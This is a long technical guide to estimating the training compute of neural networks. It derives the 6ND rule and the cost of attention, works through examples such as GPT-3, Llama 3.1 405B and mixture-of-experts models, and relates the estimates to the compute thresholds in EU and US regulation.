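# How to estimate the training compute of a deep learning model: counting operations, and using hardware and time

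## What training compute is and the two ways to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, puts the total at about 700,000 FLOP for the Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, and up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.

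Few developers publish their models' training compute, so other people estimate it in two ways. Operation counting calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. A hardware-time estimate uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. Both give an answer in FLOP. Because the two methods use mostly different information, one can serve as a check on the other.

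### An amount and a speed

FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. It is a speed, like kilometres per hour, while FLOP is an amount, like kilometres. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the EU's rules, notes that the mix-up is surprisingly common, even in official documents. The worked examples in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an influential analysis from 2018, use the same ending for both, with "GFLOPS" for the work in one pass through a network and "TFLOPS" for the speed of a graphics card.

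Some rules set limits on both total operations and operations per second, so confusing the two units changes what the rules appear to cover. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, according to Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The order also covered large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster running at that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A reader who mistook the cluster threshold for a total would think the order applied to training runs a million times smaller than it did. Proposals for international agreements also use both units. One listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit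 training above 10²⁷ FLOP and, separately, processing speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

### The terms that go into an estimate

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding many numbers. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. N is the number of parameters the network uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. Training consists of forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute how each parameter should change. A backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as a forward pass.

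The chips used for training are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers state a peak speed in FLOP/s for each chip, which depends on the number format, or how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses eight. Fewer bits usually mean a higher peak, so using the peak for the wrong format can make an estimate badly wrong. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, averages the peaks of chips in common use in 2021 and gets 6.47 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for FP32 and 3.66 × 10¹⁴ for FP16, more than five times as much.

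No large training run keeps its chips at peak speed, partly because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves. If a run's utilisation hasn't been reported, Epoch AI suggests assuming 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks.

### Multiply-adds and petaFLOP/s-days

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying an input by a parameter and adding the result to a running sum. Modern chips do both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which is usually counted as two FLOP, one for each operation. Nvidia follows this convention in its specifications, calculating peak performance as the number of cores times the clock frequency times two.

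Some papers report multiply-adds instead, and some profilers (programs that measure other programs as they run) record a fused multiply-add as one FLOP. The resulting factor-of-two error is easy to miss because nothing else in the calculation looks wrong. OpenAI's estimate for ResNet, an image-recognition network, starts with 11.4 billion multiply-adds per forward pass and doubles that figure to get FLOP. Comparing an undoubled count with a manufacturer's peak would also make the chips' utilisation appear half as high as it really was.

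Older work often states training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 10²⁰, which is convenient for order-of-magnitude estimates but about 16% too high.

### The two formulas

| | Operation counting | Hardware-time estimate |
|---|---|---|
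| Formula | FLOP per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs | chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation |
| Short form for a transformer | 6 × N × D | None |
| What the estimator needs | The architecture, or at least the number of parameters; the amount of data; the number of times training went through it | The number and type of chips; how long they ran; the number format; the utilisation |

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. The 3 in the counting formula accounts for one forward pass plus a backward pass, which takes twice as many operations. For a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, a forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Multiplying that by 3 gives the 6 in the short form.

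GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The count is therefore

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days, so a machine sustaining one petaFLOP/s would have needed ten years. The factor of 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which applies the same formula to estimate the carbon emissions of many models, uses 6 but gives a typical range of 5 to 8. For GPT-3, that range gives 2.6 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

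A hardware-time estimate is just as short. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, breaks down the compute of a smaller model into stages, and one of those stages occupied eight Nvidia B200 chips for 900 seconds. With a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilisation of 0.30, the result is

8 × 900 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.30 = 4.86 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The report uses the EU's notation, in which N is the number of chips. Elsewhere, N nearly always means the number of parameters, so it helps to check which meaning a document uses.

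Operation counting is generally the more accurate method, according to Communications of the ACM, while hardware and running time are often easier to establish when the architecture is complicated. The main source of error in the hardware formula tends to be utilisation, which outsiders often have to guess. The estimate is proportional to utilisation, so if the true value is 0.45 and the estimator assumes 0.30, the estimate is a third too low.

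### Where the methods come from

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used both methods in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*. They counted operations when a paper gave enough detail. When it didn't, they estimated compute from GPU time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. In most cases they also confirmed the figures with the researchers who built the system. They aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

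OpenAI used both methods to estimate the training compute of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet's developers had reported training on two GTX 580 graphics cards for five to six days. At 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s per card and 33% utilisation, that comes to 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. Counting operations, based on 1.2 million images, 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, gave 0.0054. The two estimates agree within 10%, which is closer than the hardware method can be relied on to get, because the 33% was an assumption and the range of five to six days alone adds an uncertainty of nearly 10%.

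In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues turned the two methods into a step-by-step guide, hosted by Epoch AI, with tables of operations for common network layers and advice on what to assume when a paper omits details. They also applied the methods to more than 120 systems. Amodei and Hernandez, using about 15 systems, had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) reports a doubling time closer to six months, based on the larger dataset. The individual estimates were rough. In a footnote, the team says it often assumed a utilisation of 10%, though its guide's default for language models is 30%, and often guessed the chip from the year of publication. Errors of this size matter less for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude than for any single model.

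### Why anyone needs the number

Forecasters use training compute to track how fast AI developers are scaling up, and studies of scaling have found it to be among the best predictors of a model's performance. Lawmakers need to know the training compute of individual models.

The lower of the EU's two thresholds, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model above it that can generate language, or images or video from text, is indicatively a "general-purpose AI model", and its provider has duties. The law firm Freshfields points out that a narrow model above the threshold, such as one that only transcribes speech, is not in this category, while a sufficiently general model below it can be. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, but even 10²³ covers many models. In July 2025,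 The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much compute and another 126 that might have it.

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists this presumption as in force. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold,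 and that tens of models looked likely to pass it within months, but that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman (May 2026), developers who train models above it must meet transparency and incident-reporting requirements and face penalties of up to $1 million for violations. GPT-3's training compute, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, is above the EU's lower threshold but about 1/32 of the higher one and less than 1/300 of California's.

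Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that regulators like compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can in principle check it. They concede that the link between a model's initial training compute and its capabilities has weakened as developers have added other ways of improving models. The Commission (2025) offers the same two methods of estimation, which it calls "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". Many developers don't need a precise estimate. *Thomson* puts its largest model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and its chips could have done only 7.1 × 10²³ even at 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches. Precision matters more near a threshold, because a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could fall on either side of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold if the estimate may be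 off by a factor of two either way.

Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own compute figures, and none has set up an independent technical way to verify them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The public often has no figure. None of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 stated its compute unambiguously, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

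Recent disclosure is little better. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against criteria from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what AI developers disclose. Only two releases met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, which requires developers to explain how they arrived at the number. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 states 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, the main stage of training, but did not meet the criterion because it gives no method. Some kind of figure is therefore available more often than two times in 41. Disclosure also does not reliably improve with time. OLMo 2, an open-source model, met the criterion, but its successor OLMo 3 did not.

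The same audit suggests that operation counting is usable more often than the hardware method. Operation counting mostly needs the number of parameters, which anyone can read off freely downloadable weights, and the size of the training data, which 37 of the 41 releases stated. Calculating D also requires knowing how many times training repeated the data. The number and type of chips were disclosed for 19 releases. Only two met the criterion for training time, but it required both the elapsed time and the total hardware hours, and the hardware hours alone would be enough for an estimate.

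The developers of all these models released the weights. According to Digital Magazin, closed models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini have no official totals, and the figures in circulation are estimates.

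## Counting the operations of a transformer

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, so knowing how to count the operations in one matrix product is enough to count most of those in a training run. The 6 in the 6ND rule comes from such a count. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are a minor share of the total for most large models but can outnumber all the others when a small model trains on long texts.

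### One matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns gives a new matrix with m rows and n columns. Each entry of the result is a sum of k products, which takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions, or about 2k operations. There are m × n entries, so the total is

2 × m × k × n FLOP.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices therefore takes about two billion FLOP.

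A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Most of the parameters are in matrices that turn one vector into another. A matrix that turns k numbers into n numbers has k × n parameters, and applying it to a single token takes 2 × k × n FLOP, or two FLOP per parameter. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) uses the same figure.

This result does not depend on the shape of the matrix. An estimator needs to know how many parameters a model has but not how they are arranged, so the rule works for models whose internal design is only partly public.

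### The forward pass takes 2N

A transformer is a stack of L layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the standard design, the attention block has four d × d matrices. Three turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and the fourth, the output projection, transforms the result of the attention step. The feed-forward block uses one matrix to expand the vector from d to 4d numbers and another to shrink it back to d.

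| Part of a layer | Parameters | FLOP per token, forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 3d² | 6d² |
| Output projection | d² | 2d² |
| Feed-forward block | 8d² | 16d² |
| Whole layer | 12d² | 24d² |

With L layers, N is about 12Ld² and the forward pass takes about 24Ld² FLOP per token, which is 2N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this count to study how language models improve with size, data and compute.

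The formula for N can be tested on a published model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists a model with 40 layers, a width of 6,144 and 18.4 billion parameters. The formula gives 12 × 40 × 6,144² = 18.1 billion. A table of vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would account for about 0.3 billion more parameters, which matches the difference.

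### The backward pass takes 4N

Training adjusts each parameter using its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error changes when that parameter changes. The backward pass calculates these gradients layer by layer, starting from the output.

Take a layer that multiplies its inputs X, with m rows (one per token) and k columns, by its weights W, with k rows and n columns. When the backward pass reaches this layer, it already has the gradients for the layer's outputs, a matrix G with m rows and n columns. It then needs two products:

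- **Gradients for the weights.** The computer multiplies X, turned on its side so that it has k rows and m columns, by G. This takes 2mkn FLOP and shows how to change W.
- **Gradients for the inputs.** The computer multiplies G by W turned on its side, with n rows and k columns. This also takes 2mkn FLOP. The result is what the layer below needs to calculate its own gradients.

The backward pass computes two matrix products for each layer, and each takes as many operations as the forward pass through that layer. For a model with N parameters, the backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOP per token. Adding the 2N of the forward pass gives 6N per token, or 6 × N × D for a training run on D tokens.

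The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward operations has exceptions. Epoch AI points out that the ratio is one to one in a network's first layer, which needs no gradients for its inputs because training does not change the data. This barely affects a language model, because the inputs to its first matrices come from a table of trainable vectors, which also need gradients. Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter takes four FLOP per token instead of six, because it needs no weight gradient.

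A formula copied from elsewhere may count extra operations. For models trained on very long texts, Erben and colleagues refer readers to a formula in the appendix of *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). It starts with 96, where the plain count has 3 × 24 = 72, because the training run it describes repeated the forward pass to save memory. The European Commission's guidelines say that developers need not count such repeats, so using the formula unchanged gives a result a third too high.

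### The optimiser, normalisation and biases

After each batch of training text, an algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradients to update the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with the optimiser AdamW, which needs perhaps 20 operations per parameter for each update. The forward and backward passes take six operations per parameter for every token in the batch. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, the batches grew to 16 million tokens. At that size, the passes take 96 million operations per parameter, and the update increases the total by about one part in five million.

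Batch size matters more in other networks than in transformers. Epoch AI gives a backward-to-forward ratio of three to one for networks that update their weights after very few examples, because the update then takes about as many operations as a forward pass. A transformer applies the same parameters to every token, so even a batch of one 2,048-token text spreads the update over 2,048 tokens. An update of twenty operations per parameter is then 0.16% of the 12,288 operations per parameter in the forward and backward passes.

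Normalisation rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a manageable range, and a bias is a constant that a layer adds to each of its outputs. Both use only a few operations for each number in the vector, so their operation count grows with d, while that of the matrices grows with d². At Llama 3.1 405B's width of d = 16,384, the matrices in a standard layer take about 393,000 FLOP for every number in a token's vector. Normalisation and biases add at most a few dozen FLOP to that, which is too little to noticeably change the total.

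Current practice is to leave out optimiser updates, normalisation and other operations that treat each number separately. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, counts only the matrix, convolution and attention work in each training step. The excluded operations take up time on a chip because they move a lot of data for little arithmetic, so they affect utilisation much more than they affect the operation count.

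### Embeddings and the output layer

The first layer of a language model is the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up and copies the vector for each input token. This takes no arithmetic, so the table adds parameters but practically no FLOP.

The output layer, at the top of the model, scores how likely each vocabulary token is to come next. It has as many parameters as the embedding table, d for each of V vocabulary tokens, but unlike the table it is used in a matrix product, which takes 2dV FLOP per token in the forward pass and 6dV in total. A strict count therefore includes the output layer in N and leaves out the embedding table. Some models use one table for both, and the strict count then includes it once.

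The distinction is trivial for a large model. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of 128,000, so each table has 2.1 billion parameters, or half a percent of the total. In a very small model, the vocabulary can account for nearly all the parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 5 million to 902 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. Leaving out the output layer as well would reduce the count by 8% for the largest model and by 94% for the smallest.

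Leaving the output layer out of the compute count contributed to a well-known disagreement about how model size should grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues, who left it out, concluded that the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.88, so developers with more compute should spend most of it on bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5, which means increasing model size and data at about the same rate. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the older result on one dataset, they got an exponent of 0.84. Counting the output layer lowered it to 0.71, and further corrections to the training settings lowered it to 0.50.

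Researchers still use different conventions for counting operations. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three: six times the parameters without embeddings, six times all parameters, and a formula that includes attention. The fitted scaling exponents change with the formula. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also warns that ignoring embeddings biases estimates for small models. Comparing two papers' compute figures for models with a few million parameters therefore requires checking which parameters each paper includes in N. For models with at least a few billion parameters, the developer's published parameter count is good enough.

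Miscounting vocabulary tables can also hide a mistake made elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, adds up the original Transformer of 2017 layer by layer and gets 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap arises in the attention blocks, where Epoch AI's sum uses an input of 64 numbers for the query, key and value matrices instead of the token's full vector of 1,024. With the right input size, the layer-by-layer sum becomes 9.3 × 10¹⁸, close to the 6ND estimate. The error is hard to spot because the documentation also counts three separate vocabulary tables, where the original model shared a single one, so its parameter total still matches the reported 213 million. 6ND is therefore a useful check even when the full architecture is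 known.

### The cost of attention

Every operation counted so far involves a parameter. Attention also multiplies tokens' vectors by each other, and the parameter count N does not determine how many of these multiplications there are.

Suppose a text has s tokens. In each layer, the model compares a token's query with the keys of all s tokens. One comparison multiplies d pairs of numbers and adds them up, so s comparisons take 2sd FLOP. The model then adds up the s value vectors, weighting each by the result of its comparison, which takes another 2sd. The forward pass thus needs 4sd FLOP per token in each layer. Both steps are matrix products in which both inputs need gradients, so the backward pass again costs twice as much. The total for L layers is

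12 × L × d × s FLOP per token.

This figure assumes that every token attends to the whole text. Language models that predict the next token use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has one token to look at and the last has s, for an average of about s/2. Causal attention therefore needs half as much:

6 × L × d × s FLOP per token.

Both versions are in use, often without a label. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* uses the full count, while Kaplan and colleagues' formula uses the causal count. Porian and colleagues found the full count in two other influential papers and think their authors probably overlooked the causal structure. The model's mathematics requires only the causal count, but some software calculates all the comparisons and then discards those with later tokens, so the chips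 may perform the full count. To compare a count with a published utilisation figure, an estimator should use the publisher's convention.

Dividing the attention term by 6N shows when it matters. With N = 12Ld², the full version gives

12Lds ÷ (6 × 12Ld²) = s / (6d),

and the causal version gives s / (12d). The number of layers cancels, so what matters is the length of the text relative to the width of the model. For the 18.4-billion-parameter model above, which had a context of 2,048 tokens, the full ratio is 2,048 / (6 × 6,144) = 5.6%. Putting the model's actual parameter count into the longer formula gives 5.5%.

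The ratio holds only if the layers have roughly the standard proportions, the vocabulary tables are a small part of the model, and every layer attends over the whole context. The training texts must also fill that context, since a token in a short document has few others to attend to unless the developers let attention run across document boundaries.

If L and d are known, attention can be counted without assuming that N equals 12Ld². Porian and colleagues define an effective model size, N + Lds, that can replace N in the 6ND rule. The Lds term accounts for causal attention.

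### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's report gives the details needed for a fuller count of its largest Llama 3.1 model: 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The short rule gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, which suggests that it used the same rule.

The model differs from the standard design in two ways that nearly cancel out in the parameter count. Its key and value matrices are one-sixteenth of the usual size, and its feed-forward block has three somewhat smaller matrices instead of the usual two. Each layer therefore has 11.9d² parameters instead of 12d². The 126 layers have 401.6 billion parameters in total, and the two vocabulary tables bring the model's total to 405.8 billion. The smaller key and value matrices do not reduce the attention term, because the model still makes the same number of comparisons.

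| Context length | 6N, per token | Attention, full | Attention, causal | Increase over 6N (full / causal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 2.43 × 10¹² | 0.20 × 10¹² | 0.10 × 10¹² | 8% / 4% |
| 131,072 tokens | 2.43 × 10¹² | 3.25 × 10¹² | 1.62 × 10¹² | 134% / 67% |

At the longer context, full attention would take more operations than all the work done with the parameters. Meta says it left long texts until late in training because of this growth. After a brief start at 4,096 tokens, it used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the run. It then trained on about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total, while raising the context in six stages to 128K (131,072 tokens).

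Erben and colleagues compared the short rule with a detailed count for this model. Assuming that about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, they arrived at 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which they describe as a difference of about 6%. Their figure is close to the causal count, which adds 4.2% for 95% of the tokens and 66.8% for the other 5%, for a total of 4.07 × 10²⁵. The full count would give 4.35 × 10²⁵.

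Even 4.06 × 10²⁵ is probably somewhat high, because only the end of the long-context stage used the maximum sequence length. If Meta had trained on 8,192-token sequences throughout, the causal total would be 3.95 × 10²⁵. Meta also packed several documents into one sequence and blocked attention between them, so a token in a 1,000-token document never attended to more than 1,000 tokens. The number of operations required mathematically is therefore between 3.8 and 4.1 × 10²⁵. All of these figures are about four times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so the choice between them makes no legal difference.

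### Small models with long contexts

The 6ND rule fits Llama 3.1 405B unusually well because the model is so wide. The table shows how much causal attention adds to 6ND for narrower models, calculated as Lds/N. The smallest model, with 612 million parameters, is one that Porian and colleagues trained. They used only the 2,048-token context, and the other columns show how much attention would add for the same design at longer contexts.

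| Model | Layers | Width | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 612 million parameters | 26 | 1,312 | 11% | 46% | 183% | 731% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 3% | 13% | 54% | 215% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 2% | 8% | 31% | 123% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 1% | 4% | 17% | 67% |

At 32,768 tokens, the smallest model would need nearly three times as much compute as 6ND suggests, and the largest would need a sixth more. Text length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether 6ND is accurate enough. Erben and colleagues suggest switching to a more detailed formula if training happens mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. That threshold is reasonable for the largest models, but for a model with a width of 1,312, 6ND is already off by almost half at 8,192 tokens.

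The shortcut s/(12d) is also less accurate for small models. For the 612-million-parameter model at 2,048 tokens, it gives 13%, while the direct calculation gives 11.4%. The shortcut assumes the model has 12Ld² parameters, but the output layer adds another 66 million, which makes attention a smaller share of the work. In the smallest models, the output layer is such a large part of the total that attention's share stops rising as models shrink. Across the 16 models, attention adds between 10% and 21%, with the peak at 37 million parameters, above the smallest size.

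Few developers would train a small model entirely on long sequences. If 5% of the tokens came in 32,768-token sequences and the rest in 2,048-token ones, attention would add 20% to the 612-million-parameter model's total. That is more than the 6% or 7% for Llama 3.1 405B but far less than the 183% in the table. The estimator needs the sequence lengths used in training and roughly how many tokens were processed at each length. Little about either can be inferred from the maximum context that a developer advertises.

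### Footnote 13 of the EU guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines give 6ND as an approximation for "some dense large language models", with P in place of N for the number of parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Footnote 13 defines "large" as having significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. This condition is meant to ensure that the attention term is negligible.

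The test cannot do that, because it compares the context length with the number of parameters, which is the wrong quantity. One-twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900, and every language model in practical use has far more parameters than that. The 612-million-parameter model would pass easily, even though attention at that length would take seven times as many operations as everything the rule counts. The model would come near failing only with a context of about seven billion tokens.

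The one-twelfth evidently comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whom the guidelines cite in the next footnote. Their condition is that the model's width, d, should be greater than s/12. Someone adapting it seems to have replaced the width with the parameter count. The small model clearly fails the original test, since its width of 1,312 is far below 10,900.

If d is exactly s/12, causal attention takes as much compute as all the work with the parameters, so the true total is double the 6ND estimate. 6ND is therefore inaccurate for a model that only just meets the original condition, with d slightly above s/12. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because most of their models were far wider than s/12, with a context of 1,024 tokens in most runs. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting, leaves out this margin when it describes attention as a small correction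 for any context shorter than 12 times the width. Llama 3.1 405B meets that condition at 131,072 tokens, but causal attention adds 67% to the estimate.

A more useful test is whether leaving out attention causes more error than the estimator can accept. Causal attention adds less than 10% to the operation count if the context is shorter than about 1.2 times the width. Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30%. Attention alone adds that much when the context is 3.6 times the width, which is about 59,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B but only about 5,000 for a model with a width of 1,312.

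For the largest models, the error in footnote 13 mostly doesn't matter, because they are wide and their developers train them mainly on shorter texts. It could matter near the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, where models this small already appear. The guidelines' examples include a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, for which 6ND gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer trained the 612-million-parameter design on 25 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, the model would pass the footnote's test, and 6ND would give 9.2 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. With causal attention included, the total is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third above the threshold.

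## Counting other architectures, and counting with software

The 6ND rule works when a model uses each parameter once per token. Some models skip most of their parameters for any given token, and others apply the same parameters at thousands of places in a single image. Epoch AI's 2022 guide covers both cases with a broader rule that a forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection. A connection is one use of a parameter, so the estimator has to work out how often the network uses each parameter.

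### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in a transformer layer with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small matrix called the router scores the experts for each token, and the token goes through only the k experts with the highest scores. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. N in the 6ND rule is therefore the number of active parameters:

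active parameters = parameters outside the experts + layers × k × parameters per expert.

Some models also have a shared expert that every token goes through. Its parameters belong in the first term.

OpenAI released the weights of one such model, gpt-oss-20b, in 2025. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) lists its dimensions: 24 layers, each with 32 experts of 24.9 million parameters, of which a token uses four. All the experts together have 24 × 32 × 24.9 million = 19.1 billion parameters. The model has 20.3 billion in total, which leaves 1.2 billion for everything else. The active parameters are then

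1.2 billion + 24 × 4 × 24.9 million = 3.6 billion,

which matches the published figure. Using the total would make the compute estimate 5.6 times too high.

OpenAI did not publish the exact number of training tokens, so this ratio is as far as the calculation goes. *EMO* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion parameters, one billion of them active, and a training run of 1.05 trillion tokens. The count is

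6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (1.05 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Using the total instead would give 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, just short of the EU's lower threshold of 10²³. The correct figure is about a sixteenth of that threshold.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Error from using the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 3.6 times too high |
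| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 5.3 times too high |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 20.3 billion | 3.6 billion | 5.6 times too high |
| EMO | 128 | 8 | 14 billion | 1 billion | 14 times too high |

Developers often round the active parameter count heavily. OLMoE's full name includes "1B-7B", but the model has 1.3 billion active parameters, so an estimate based on the name would be almost a quarter too low. EMO's architecture largely follows OLMoE's, and its "1B" may be rounded down by a similar amount.

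Developers also disagree about whether the input embedding table counts as active. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a model with 31.75 billion parameters has 3.31 billion active without the table and 3.75 billion with it. The lower figure is the right one for compute, because looking up a vector takes no arithmetic. Using the higher figure adds 13% to the estimate, a much smaller error than the factor of 9.6 from using the total parameter count.

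*Hugging Carbon* multiplies its estimates for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to account for routing and other overheads. Much of this overhead is communication, because the experts usually sit on different chips. Sending tokens between them takes time and energy but hardly any arithmetic, so slow communication lowers utilisation rather than adding many operations. The factor therefore makes sense for carbon emissions, but it would inflate an estimate of training compute.

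### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, slide small filters across an image. A filter covers K × K pixels and all C channels (an ordinary colour image has three). At each position, the network multiplies the filter's parameters by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. A layer with D filters has K² × C × D parameters and uses all of them at every position. If the filters stop at H′ × W′ positions, the forward pass takes

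2 × K² × C × D × H′ × W′ FLOP.

Take a layer with 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels and an image of 400 × 400 pixels with five channels. The filters move two pixels at a time, so there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions. The layer has 5 × 5 × 5 × 16 = 2,000 parameters, and one image takes

2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP.

Someone who counted two FLOP per parameter per image would get 4,000, which is too low by a factor of 40,000.

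Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The 6ND rule works for them as long as D is the number of patches rather than images. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches, and the model usually adds one token for the image as a whole. A model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has about 85 million parameters in its layers, so training on one image takes 6 × 85 million × 197 = 1.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP. *Hugging Carbon*'s longer formula, which includes attention and the step that turns patches into vectors, gives 5% more.

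### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and applies the same parameters at every step. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM layer with n inputs and m outputs has four matrices, each with (n + m) × m parameters, so a forward pass takes 8 × (n + m) × m FLOP per step. The GRU, a simpler type, has three matrices and takes 6 × (n + m) × m FLOP per step.

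For text, each step is usually one token, so 6ND still works. It goes wrong if D is the number of sequences. Some networks also have parts that run only once per sequence, such as a final layer that classifies the whole text. The total is then

3 × (FLOP per step × steps per sequence + FLOP of the parts that run once) × sequences × epochs.

Epoch AI's appendix on recurrent models uses 3.5 instead of 3, which makes the result 17% higher. The 3.5 appears to be left over from an earlier assumption that the backward pass takes 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass, a ratio that another appendix still uses. The guide's main text uses a ratio of 2, which is also what the matrix products require.

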